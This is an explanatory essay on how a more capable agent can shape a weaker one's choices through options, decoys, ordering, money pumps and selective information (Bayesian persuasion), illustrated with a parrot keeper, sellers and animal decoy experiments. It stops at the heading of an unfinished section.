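# How a more capable agent can shape a weaker agent's preferences by changing its inputs

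## What does it mean to defer to revealed preferences?

Deferring to an agent's preferences means letting its choices, or what it says it wants, determine what others do for it or to it. Governments defer to citizens in this way, and shops defer to customers. Suppose a keeper wants to know whether a parrot prefers seed or fruit. The keeper puts out a bowl of each, watches which one the parrot eats from, and orders more of that food. But the keeper also decided whether to offer a third food, which bowl to put nearer the perch, and how long the parrot went without eating beforehand. If these things affect what the parrot eats, and the keeper knows how, the keeper can get the parrot to choose whichever food is cheaper and still say that the choice was the parrot's.

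Everything the keeper arranged is an input, meaning anything given to the chooser that can affect its choice. Inputs include the options, their order and appearance, information about them, and the chooser's earlier experience and bodily state. Steering means selecting inputs to get a particular choice. The term is neutral, so a keeper who puts the food a vet recommended in the nearer bowl is also steering.

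### Revealed and stated preferences

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chooses, while a stated preference is one inferred from what the agent says it wants. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938.

What people say they want and what they choose both depend on inputs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Choices also vary with a person's physical and social surroundings and with their past behaviour. Asking people what they want may therefore not avoid the keeper's problem as well as it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, an answer can be read either as a report from someone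 with privileged access to their own mind or as verbal behaviour. On the second reading, whoever words the question is in the same position as the keeper with the bowls.

An agent's behaviour also doesn't fully reveal its preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot infer from behaviour both what an agent prefers and how rationally it pursues it without assumptions about how the agent ought to choose. A parrot that takes seed over fruit may prefer seed and choose well, or prefer fruit and choose badly, and an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

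### When choices yield a ranking

The notation c(M, f), from Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), stands for the option an agent chooses from menu M under frame f. The menu is the set of options in one choice. The frame is a feature of presentation that leaves the options unchanged. The paper's examples of frames include the order of a list, the item that a retailer marks as the default, the number of advertisements for each product and the time allowed for deciding. The paper does not count information that a rational chooser would take into account as a frame, even if it arrives with the presentation.

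If the frame is held fixed, the agent's choice depends only on the menu M and can be written c(M). Samuelson's idea is that an agent who takes fruit when it could have had seed shows that fruit is at least as good for it as seed. The inference fails if the same agent takes seed another time when both are available. So an observer can infer a ranking only if the agent's choices are consistent across menus. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call this requirement property α. An agent satisfies it if, whenever it chooses an option from a menu, it also chooses that option from every subset of that menu that contains it.

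An agent's choices fit a ranking exactly when they satisfy property α. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked item available satisfies it. For the converse, let the agent choose from the full set and put its choice at the top of a list. Remove that item, let the agent choose again, put the new choice second, and continue until nothing is left. Now take any menu, and let m be its highest item on the list. The agent chose m from a set containing m and everything below it. That set includes the whole menu, so by property α the agent also chooses m from the menu. The list therefore predicts every choice. With three options, only six of the 24 possible choice functions fit a ranking.

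An observer who sees only one menu cannot test whether an agent's choices satisfy property α. Frames cause a less visible problem, because an agent can satisfy property α within each frame and still rank the options differently from one frame to another. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, the agent adds a bonus to whichever option is the default. Suppose it values fruit at 6 and seed at 5, and the default bonus is 2. It then keeps whichever one is the default, since seed as the default wins 7 to 6 and fruit as the default wins 8 to 5. Someone who always sets the same default will see consistent choices and infer a ranking that reverses when the default changes.

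Real choosers also vary from one trial to the next, so experimenters work with probabilities. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, set out the two standard conditions. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option leave the relative odds of choosing between the existing ones unchanged. Regularity is weaker: adding an option must never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. (Some economists use the longer name for property α itself.)

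Osborne and Rubinstein report a survey in which about 1,300 people answered each question. When the options were camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) and camera B (8.3, 9 megapixels), 48% chose A and 52% chose B. When the options also included camera C (8.1, 7 megapixels), which is worse than B on both counts, 30% chose A, 68% chose B and 2% chose C.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives:
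- odds of A to B with two cameras: 48/52 ≈ 0.92
- odds of A to B with three cameras: 30/68 ≈ 0.44, so the condition fails

Regularity:
- share of A: 48% to 30%, a fall, which the condition allows
- share of B: 52% to 68%, a rise, which it forbids

Camera C is a decoy, an option added to a menu to change the choice between the others. The failure of regularity is more damaging to revealed preference than the failure of independence, because a crowd of perfectly consistent people can break independence but not regularity. Suppose five people favour A and five favour B, and three of A's supporters switch to a new option that resembles A. The odds of A against B move from 5:5 to 2:5, which breaks independence, although nobody's ranking has changed. Regularity would still hold, because by property α anyone who chooses B from three cameras would also choose B from two. If the same people answered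 both camera questions, at least 16 in every 100 of them made a pair of choices that no single ranking fits.

### Why people defer to choices

The usual argument for deference is that a chooser normally knows its own interests better than an onlooker does. The parrot, for example, is the one that tastes the fruit. A separate argument is autonomy, which holds that a person's life is theirs to run, even when they run it somewhat badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* makes a related point about proposals to count only the preferences that matter for someone's well-being. If other people decide which preferences those are, paternalism is hard to avoid. Deference also has a practical justification, since an older version of the entry observes that choices and prices are often the only data economists have about large groups of people. A keeper whose animal cannot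 answer questions likewise has little besides its choices to go on.

The argument from knowledge is weaker than it first appears, even when nobody is steering the chooser. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who, through a mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes them least happy. Their choices satisfy every consistency test, yet an observer would infer the reverse of their true ranking. In a milder example, a decision maker receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would conclude that the decision maker prefers that candidate. The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that people also choose out of habit, tradition and moral commitment, so a choice need not express a judgement about the chooser's own welfare.

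These objections make choices imperfect evidence, though still much better than none. But the arguments from knowledge and from autonomy both rest on the assumption that the choice came from the chooser and not from whoever laid out the options.

### What makes one agent more capable than another

For the purposes of steering, one agent is more capable than another if it can predict the other's choices and control the other's inputs better than the other can do the same to it. Capability in this sense depends on both agents and the setting. General intelligence may help, but it is neither required nor enough. When it comes to shopping, a supermarket with years of sales records and control of the shelves is more capable than a shopper who is a brilliant mathematician.

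In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, and will pay at least a dollar for each exchange they favour. A manipulator gives them a, then offers to swap a for c, c for b, and b for a, charging a dollar each time. The victim ends up with a again and three dollars less, and the manipulator can repeat the cycle. The manipulator needs only to know the three choices and control the order in which the pairs are offered. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the scheme works only as long as the victim doesn't notice it, so a victim who can also predict the manipulator is a poor target.

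Sellers have a similar but more limited power. Salant and Siegel's *Contracts with Framing* models a seller who chooses both the menu and the frame to maximise profit. The frame temporarily makes a product or one of its attributes more attractive, and buyers who find they have overpaid return the product once the effect wears off. Returns therefore limit what the seller can gain, whereas a zoo animal has no similar way to undo its choice.

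An input can affect the choice alone, the beliefs behind it, or the underlying tastes. Osborne and Rubinstein report a survey of around 4,000 people that is close to a pure case of an effect on choice. About 51% preferred roulette A to roulette B. The survey then described the same two gambles, with the same prizes and probabilities, but split one outcome of each into two lines so that B was visibly better line by line. Only 7% still preferred A.

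Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. He is offered salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and orders salmon. The waiter then returns to say that there are also snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but he switches to steak. This violates property α, but it isn't foolish, because a restaurant that serves snails probably has a cook who can prepare a good steak. The longer menu changed the diner's beliefs about the steak without changing his tastes.

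Tastes can change too. Habituation seems to account for part of what people like to eat, and Franklin and colleagues argue more broadly that behaviour often comes before a preference and produces it. If a keeper feeds a parrot only seed for a year, the parrot may come to like seed best. In a single trial, changes in choice alone, in belief and in taste look alike, because the observer sees only that the chooser took something different. Removing the input helps to distinguish them. An effect on choice alone should then disappear, a belief will tend to last until new evidence comes in, and an acquired taste may stay for good.

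### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing someone means giving them facts relevant to a choice and letting them weigh those facts. Persuading them means openly trying to get them to make a particular choice. Manipulation is objectionable steering, and most accounts object to it because it is covert, bypasses the chooser's reasoning or works against the chooser's interests. A person can manipulate someone using only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes.

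The paper by Carroll and colleagues deals with recommender systems and language models, but the four features it uses to characterise manipulation also apply to keepers and shops. One feature is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training, much as a shop has one if doing so would increase its profit. An incentive proves little by itself, since a system may never act on it, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider intent, which they define without any claim about inner experience. A system has intent if an observer can make sense of its behaviour as reasoning or planning towards an objective. This definition helps distinguish a pattern of behaviour from an accident, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

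Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, are less sure, because the target of a guilt trip may see exactly what is happening and still give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* also lists nagging and threatening to sulk among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, though it says that not everyone would accept the whole list.

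Harm is the hardest of the four to define. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations. Some people would call that a beneficial manipulation, while others would say that overriding deliberation is itself a harm. To say that an influence left someone worse off, we also have to say what would have happened without it, and Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing this comparison involves value judgements.

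Philosophers have not settled the boundary either. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers a mistake. The paper argues that this account fails too.

The line is even harder to draw with animals. A parrot cannot know why its keeper put the bowls where they are, or assent to the arrangement, so we cannot use awareness and assent to tell a well-meaning keeper from a self-serving one. We have to judge by what the keeper intended and how the bird fares.

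## How can options, order and information change what an agent chooses?

The parrot's keeper can choose which foods to offer the bird and in what order. If a chooser can follow evidence, a more capable agent can also change what the chooser learns about each option. Adding an option or setting the order steers only choosers whose preferences are inconsistent in some way, but controlling information also works on a perfectly consistent chooser who knows what the more capable agent is trying to do.

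### Adding an option

Suppose the keeper rates foods for sweetness and crunch, and the parrot likes more of both. Food A has sweetness 2 and crunch 4, written (2, 4), and food B is (4, 2). The parrot scores each food by dividing each attribute by its range in the menu (the highest value minus the lowest) and adding the results. With only A and B on offer, both ranges are 2. A scores 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 and B scores 4/2 + 2/2 = 3, so the parrot is indifferent.

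The keeper now adds a decoy, (1, 3), which is worse than A in both respects but crunchier than B. Sweetness runs from 1 to 4, so its range is now 3, while the range of crunch is still 2:

- A: 2/3 + 4/2 ≈ 2.67
- B: 4/3 + 2/2 ≈ 2.33
- decoy: 1/3 + 3/2 ≈ 1.83

The parrot takes A. B's only advantage over A is its sweetness, and adding a food with very little sweetness makes that advantage look smaller. If the keeper adds (3, 1) instead, the range of crunch widens to 3, and B wins 2.67 to 2.33.

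A always outscores a food that is worse than A in both respects, so the keeper's decoy has to meet few requirements. If the parrot settles ties at random, adding (1, 3) raises A's share from 50% to 100%, which violates regularity.

A parrot that always divided by the same numbers would be immune to decoys, since a third food could not alter the scores of the other two. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* (Hess, Daly and Batley, 2018) states the general requirement that if an agent always takes the option with the highest utility, even when its utilities vary randomly between occasions, the difference in utility between two options cannot depend on the attributes of a third. The parrot fails this requirement because the keeper's decoys move that difference from 0 to 0.33 or −0.33. But the paper does allow circumstances from before the choice to affect utility. A month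 of very sweet food could therefore change the tastes of even a parrot that chooses consistently.

The scoring rule is too crude to describe a real parrot, because it always produces a tie between two foods when each is better in one respect. For example, (2, 4) ties with (100, 3.9), since each food leads by the full range of its better attribute.

### Where the scoring rule comes from

The rule is a simplified version of a model of the brain. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012) starts from the fact that a neuron can fire only between zero and a few hundred times a second, so its response to any value has to fall within that range. In the model, a separate group of neurons handles each attribute. The available options determine the values at which the group starts to respond and at which its response peaks. The model then adds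 up the weighted responses to get a value for each option. A new highest or lowest value can widen the range of values the group has to cover, so that the gap between two existing options produces a smaller difference in firing.

The keeper's arithmetic is the special case in which the neurons start to respond exactly at the lowest value on the menu and peak exactly at the highest. An attribute's weight is then inversely proportional to its range, and if the weights are otherwise equal, A beats B by the same 0.33. In the full model, the two end points can lie inside or outside the extremes of the menu, and noise limits how far the scale can stretch. The scale may also adjust only partly to a new menu, which would remove the absurd ties because the absolute size of an advantage would still affect the choice.

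Soltani and colleagues compared the model with the choices of 21 male students. For each student, they found a gamble with a 30% chance of a larger prize that he liked about as much as a 70% chance of $20. They then showed him versions of both gambles and a third gamble, the decoy, for eight seconds, removed one, and gave him two seconds to choose between the other two. The analysis used only the trials in which the decoy was removed. A decoy that was worse than only one of the gambles made students choose that gamble more often, while a decoy that was better than only one made them choose that one less often. So a decoy can affect a choice even if the chooser can't have it, and a shop might get the same result by displaying an item that is out of stock.

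Decoys far from the nearest gamble had a strong effect, while close ones had no significant effect. The scoring rule gives the same pattern. If the keeper replaces (1, 3) with (0, 3), the range of sweetness grows to 4, and A's lead over B rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

### Rival explanations of decoys

The effect of distance counts against an older model by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, in which each option gains value from its advantages over every other option on the menu. That model predicts that close decoys have a larger effect than distant ones. It also requires the brain to compare every pair of options, which takes more work as the menu grows, whereas a range depends only on the two extremes. But the experiment was small and included no very distant decoys, so it isn't conclusive.

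Rath and colleagues favour a different account, based on comparing options in pairs. In the simplest version, an option gets one point for each other option it beats and nothing for a tie. Suppose A and B tie, and A beats the decoy. If B doesn't beat the decoy, A has one point and B has none. If B also beats the decoy, A and B have one point each, so the decoy gives A no advantage over B.

Adding the food (2, 3) would help to distinguish this account from range normalisation. It is as sweet as A but less crunchy, so A beats it. If B does not beat it too, this account predicts that A will score higher than B overall. Range normalisation still predicts a tie between A and B, because the new food widens neither range.

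Rath and colleagues tested their account by asking people to judge the size of shapes. With star shapes, the decoy was clearly worse than one of the main shapes and much less clearly worse than the other, and it shifted choices towards the first. With rectangles in a triangular layout, where this asymmetry was weaker, the decoy had no overall effect. The paper suggests that decoys may fail elsewhere because people already strongly prefer one of the main options or don't notice that the decoy is worse. However, a study that used films as the options and tried to avoid these problems also found no effect. Researchers have found decoy effects in animals and in shoppers, but not in every setting they have tested.

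Some economists explain decoys as a source of information. In their models, according to Soltani and colleagues, a consumer who isn't sure what to prefer infers what is worth having from what is available, like the diner who ordered steak after hearing about the snails. If so, a chooser who learns that the keeper picked the menu to sell A should stop responding to the decoy. If the effect comes from the scaling of neural responses instead, knowing why the menu was picked may not help.

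### Setting the order

The order in which options are presented can also determine what an agent chooses, even when the menu stays the same. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The keeper offers two of the three, then offers the one the agent picks alongside the remaining option. The agent doesn't look ahead and takes whichever of the two it prefers each time.

| Keeper wants | First choice | Agent takes | Second choice | Agent ends with |
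|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | B | B or A | A |
| B | C or A | C | C or B | B |
| C | A or B | A | A or C | C |

The keeper can get the option it wants by holding that option back until the second choice. By then, the agent has already rejected the only option that could beat it. Political scientists call this power over the order of decisions agenda-setting.

If an agent ranked the options consistently, the keeper could not change its final choice by reordering the rounds. The agent's favourite would beat both alternatives, so it would win whichever round it appeared in. The keeper could still change the choice by leaving the favourite out.

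A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. In an example from Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, three board members vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The members' own rankings are perfectly consistent:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

If Alice chairs the board, she can put X against Y first. X wins but then loses to Z, her favourite, so she gets the result she wants by majority vote. Bob or Carol could do the same for X or Y if they were chair. Anyone claiming that a decision reflects the board's preferences should therefore check who set the agenda.

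A single agent can also look cyclic when it isn't. Suppose a parrot has Alice's ranking on a third of days, Bob's on another third and Carol's on the rest. Over many days, it picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each. Hess and colleagues give a test, called the triangle inequalities, for agents whose preferences vary randomly but who maximise utility on each occasion. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must add up to at least 1 and no more than 2. The parrot's add up to exactly 2, so it passes, while the agent in the table has a total of 3 and fails.

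On any one day, the order cannot change what this parrot ends up with. But the keeper could offer the first pair today and the second on another day. Suppose the keeper wants the parrot to end up with X, and the parrot's rankings on the two days are independent. The keeper first offers Y and Z, then offers X against whichever the parrot picked. The parrot picks Y with probability 2/3, and then prefers X to Y with probability 2/3. Otherwise it picks Z, and then prefers X to Z with probability 1/3. The parrot therefore ends up with X with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56%, compared with 33% if it chose from all three at once. An agent that is consistent at every moment may still be steerable if its tastes vary and someone else decides when it chooses.

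### Money pumps

If the agent pays for each exchange, the same cycle costs it money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the manipulator described earlier ran one by charging a dollar for each swap of A for C, C for B and B for A. More generally, Bales calls an agent exploitable if a series of trades it is willing to make guarantees the loss of something it values.

The agent itself recognises the loss. It prefers having A to having A and three dollars less, yet it wanted to make every swap that led there. The scheme only requires each fee to be small enough that the agent still wants the swap, and it doesn't depend on the outcome of any gamble.

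Philosophers also use money pumps to argue for expected utility theory, which says an agent should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Bales considers four conditions that together make an agent behave as if it did this. Its preferences must be complete (it can compare any two prospects) and transitive (they contain no cycles), and they must satisfy continuity and a condition on mixing gambles. According to Bales, philosophers have found money pump arguments for every condition except continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is 0.1% or far smaller. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets some reduction in risk for its penny.

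### Defences against money pumps

One defence is to look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will make at most three offers and will leave if the agent refuses one. It can reason backwards from the last offer. If it ever holds B, it will pay to get A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, and it prefers C to A, so it would refuse that swap. Knowing this, it pays one dollar to swap A for C and stops there. By its own preferences this is no loss, because it has paid for something it prefers to A.

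A trader who expects the agent to look ahead can use a different sequence. The agent holds A, and the trader makes these offers in turn, with any acceptance ending the dealings:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept the earlier swap for B, since it prefers B to ending up with C. It pays the small fee at the start because it prefers keeping A, even after the fee, to ending up with B. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, so the fee only protects it from its own later choices.

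Even when an agent looks ahead, a keeper who knows how it reasons can still get any of the three outcomes by setting the order. Suppose the keeper offers A or B, followed by C. The agent sees that choosing A would mean ending up with C, so it chooses B and keeps it. This order now yields B instead of C. Similarly, starting with B or C now yields C, and starting with C or A yields A.

An agent could instead refuse to trade, so that nobody can pump money out of it. But it would also turn down trades that would benefit it, and whoever decides what it starts with would decide what it ends up with. A narrower rule is never to buy back something it has given up. This stops the pump after two swaps, but by then the agent has paid two dollars to end up with B, which it likes less than the A it started with.

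Resolute choice means adopting a plan at the start and sticking to it, even when a later step goes against the agent's preference at that point. A resolute agent would never adopt a plan that ends with A and three dollars less, since keeping A is better. It can also refuse every offer in the sequence that defeats an agent who only looks ahead. But its preferences can't determine which plan to adopt, because whether it plans to end up with A, B or C, it prefers another outcome. Something else has to decide, and a more capable agent may be able to influence that too, for instance by suggesting a plan first.

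A cyclic agent could also stop having cyclic preferences. Bales, who examines whether advanced AI systems would avoid exploitation, doubts that this is always worth the trouble. Being exploitable harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the goods to trade. Company boards still use majority votes, which can produce cyclic preferences, despite fierce competition. This suggests that the harm is small or that voting has other benefits. These points are less reassuring in the parrot's case, because its keeper knows what it prefers and owns all the food.

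Bales also points out that people usually take advantage of one another in ways that don't depend on inconsistent preferences, such as making threats, giving false information or understanding the stock market better. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would be vulnerable to all of these, and a seller can steer it even without threats or lies.

### Choosing what the buyer learns

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly to a judge. The model applies equally well to a sale. Suppose a product suits a buyer with probability 0.3, and both the buyer and the seller know this probability. The buyer gains 1 from buying a suitable product, loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one and gets 0 from not buying. The product is therefore worth buying if the probability that it is suitable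 is at least 0.5.

If the buyer learns nothing, the probability that the product is suitable stays at 0.3 and the buyer doesn't buy. If a test reveals whether the product is suitable, the buyer buys whenever it is, which is 30% of the time. The seller can sell more often by using a less accurate test, which always gives a positive result for a suitable product and gives one for an unsuitable product with probability 3/7.

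Out of 100 such products, 30 are suitable, and the test recommends all of them. It also recommends 70 × 3/7 = 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones and rejects the other 40. A recommended product is therefore suitable with probability 30/60 = 0.5, which is just high enough for the buyer to buy it.

| What the buyer learns | Suitable products bought | Unsuitable products bought | Sales | Buyer's average payoff |
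|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| The truth | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| The seller's test result | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 |

The buyer knows exactly how the test works and why the seller chose it. Nobody lies, and the buyer draws the right conclusion from each result. Yet half of the purchases are mistakes, and the losses from them cancel the gains from the good purchases.

The buyer is as well off as with no information. No test the seller could choose would leave a rational buyer worse off than that, because the buyer can always ignore the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real persuasion systematically harms people, those people are probably not fully rational. But whether the seller has done the buyer a disservice depends on what the chosen test is compared with, because a test that revealed the truth would have been worth 0.3 to the buyer on average.

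In the example, a recommendation leaves the buyer indifferent, and an indifferent buyer is assumed to buy. The result doesn't depend on this assumption. If the test recommends unsuitable products with probability 0.42 instead of 3/7 (about 0.43), a recommended product is suitable with probability 0.505, so the buyer strictly prefers to buy. Sales are then 59.4%, and the buyer's average payoff is only 0.006.

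The seller also has a reason to be completely honest about bad news. Rejecting a suitable product would lose a sale, so the seller's best test rejects only products that are certain to be unsuitable. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers frankly that a car isn't for them, which makes his advice to everyone else more credible. In the simple model of advertising that this example illustrates, the firm takes all the consumer's surplus.

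If the buyer started out more optimistic, with a prior probability of 0.6, they would buy without any information, so the seller would do best to reveal nothing. The buyer's average payoff would then be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0.6 if the seller revealed the truth.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the persuader's best test either more or less informative. A seller that wants nearly the same thing as the buyer has more reason to share what it knows, but it may also need to reveal less to get its way.

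### What limits the seller

The buyer's beliefs must average to the prior probability, which is 0.3 here. With the seller's test, the buyer believes 0.5 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. No test can produce more sales, because every purchase requires a belief of at least 0.5, so if more than 60% of occasions led to a purchase, the average would exceed 0.3. In general, when the buyer wouldn't buy without information, the highest possible rate of sales is the prior divided by the belief needed to buy. With the same threshold of 0.5, a product that is suitable only 5% of the time could sell on up to 10% of occasions.

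The model also assumes that the seller commits to the test and to reporting the result. If the seller could look at the product in private and then say anything, it would recommend every product. Its recommendations would then carry no information, so the buyer would go back to not buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in some settings. For example, American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and a customer who tries out a piece of software sees the result directly. A less committed seller can do no better than in the model, so 60% is still the maximum.

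The seller can sometimes reach that ceiling without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers a sender who runs tests in private and discloses only the results it likes. For example, a drug company might run several trials and submit the best one. The sender can always run at least one test and cannot fake a result, but the receiver doesn't see how many tests it ran. If the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, there is an equilibrium in which it does as well as a committed sender.

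This works because the receiver takes selective reporting into account. Suppose the buyer knows the seller has time for two tests. The seller chooses a test that always recommends a suitable product and recommends an unsuitable one with probability 0.244. The seller runs it twice and shows the buyer a recommendation if either run produces one. An unsuitable product then gets at least one recommendation with probability 1 − 0.756² ≈ 3/7, and sales are again 60%. Each test has to be stricter than a single test would be, because the buyer knows the seller had two chances.

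The result depends on evidence that the receiver can verify. Arieli and Stewart note that the sender typically does worse in models where it can send any message or designs the test after learning the truth. Some work on selective disclosure also finds that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, senders that disclose selectively cannot always do as well as a committed sender.

Other sources of information may also limit the seller, but a weak one might not. Suppose an independent reviewer identifies half of the unsuitable products and never criticises a suitable one. With the original test, the reviewer would warn the buyer about 15 of the 30 unsuitable products that the test recommends. But a seller who knows about the reviewer can make its own test less accurate, so that it recommends 60 of the 70 unsuitable products. The reviewer warns the buyer about 30 of those, and the buyer still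 buys the other 30 along with the 30 suitable products. Sales return to 60%, and the buyer's average payoff returns to zero.

Once the reviewer catches more than 4/7 of unsuitable products, the seller can no longer make up for the lost sales. If the reviewer catches 80%, the seller can sell at most the 30 suitable products and the 14 unsuitable ones the reviewer misses. The buyer's average payoff is then 0.16.

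Rivals that choose their own tests can help the buyer more than a reviewer with a fixed error rate can. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) found, in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, that when senders can choose any signal, more competition tends to make them reveal more information. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar senders who each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal. They disclose more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure when there are very many. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver deals with only one sender but can choose which. If the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information.

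Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a single sender in the laboratory used a noisy signal, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts, and that receivers followed it. Two competing senders who took turns revealed more information in total. The shop's customers are in a different position from the parrot's keeper because they can often ask someone else.

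Consistent preferences would protect the parrot from decoys and from a keeper who controls the order of its choices, but they don't protect the buyer. The buyer has a fixed ranking of outcomes with no cycles and reasons correctly about probabilities, yet buys 0%, 30% or 60% of the time depending on the test. Anyone inferring buyers' preferences from sales figures also has to know what the seller let the buyers find out.

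## Do animals choose differently when an inferior option is added?

Biologists have offered decoys to hummingbirds, bees, jays, starlings, bats, monkeys and slime mould. Most of these experiments use food, because an animal will choose between the same foods hundreds of times. Classic models of foraging assume that an animal values each food independently of the other options, for example by the energy it supplies per second. An animal that chose this way would satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity.

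### Hummingbirds

Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, tested 16 wild male rufous hummingbirds in the Rocky Mountains of Alberta. The artificial flowers were wells of sugar water in a plastic plate, each surrounded by a coloured ring that marked its type. In one treatment, each bird chose between a sweet flower and a large flower. In the other, it also had a decoy. Half of the birds had the decoy treatment first. The colours changed between treatments, so the birds had to learn the flower types again. The shares below cover each bird's last 100 visits in each treatment.

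| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gain (joules per second) | Visits without decoy | Visits with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 15 | 40% | 81.9 | 41% | 28% |
| Large | 45 | 30% | 92.0 | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 | – | 17% |

The decoy was smaller and less sweet than the sweet flower, but sweeter than the large one. Experiments on people suggested that adding it would make the sweet flower more popular, and dividing each attribute by its range gives the same prediction. Instead, the birds' odds of choosing the large flower over the sweet one rose from 1.45 to 1.92, which violates independence. If the decoy had no effect, a difference at least this big would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.039). Regularity held for the group as a whole, because the shares of both flowers fell.

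Some individual birds did break regularity. One bird's visits to the large flower rose from 45 to 54 when the decoy was added, even though it also visited the decoy 25 times. Seven of the 16 birds increased their visits to one of the original flowers, but two of them did so by only one or two visits in 100, which is weak evidence of a change in preference.

Bateson and colleagues suspected that the birds had attended mainly to volume, which varied far more than sweetness did. The decoy held 10 microlitres, much closer to the sweet flower's 15 than to the large flower's 45, so it may have taken most of its visits from the sweet flower. That would explain the change in the odds, but not why some birds visited the large flower more often than before.

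The same researchers, Bateson, Healy and Hurly, ran a better balanced test the following year, reported in *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (2003). They offered the birds a sweet flower of 20 microlitres at 40% sugar and a large one of 40 microlitres at 20%. One decoy (10 microlitres at 30%) was worse in both volume and concentration than the sweet flower only. The other (30 microlitres at 10%) was worse in both than the large flower only. The birds' choices again violated independence, but this time in the predicted direction. Each decoy increased their preference for the flower that was better than it in both respects, as decoys often do with people.

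### Jays, bees and slime mould

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a relatively unattractive third option changed both species' relative preference between the original two, violating independence. The jays also violated regularity, because they chose one of the original options more often in absolute terms after the third was added. Differences in taste among birds with consistent preferences could not explain this increase.

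Both species shifted towards the option that the added one resembled. The older similarity hypothesis predicts the opposite, because a new option should compete mainly with whatever is most like it. The hummingbirds in the 2002 study behaved more as that hypothesis predicts. These experiments show that a third option can affect an animal's choices, but the direction of the effect differed between them.

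Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, studied a slime mould, a single-celled organism that is not an animal, has no brain and feeds by spreading over its food. One food was 3% oatmeal in the dark and the other was 5% oatmeal in bright light. Bright light easily damages the organism, according to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, so the richer food was also the more dangerous one. The decoy was 1% oatmeal in the dark, which was poorer than the 3% food and no safer, but safer than the 5% food.

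According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose one of the two original foods much more often when a third was added, which violates regularity. Slime moulds have no neurons, so the scaling of neural responses, which may explain why decoys affect people, can't be the only cause of the effect.

### Were the animals just hungrier?

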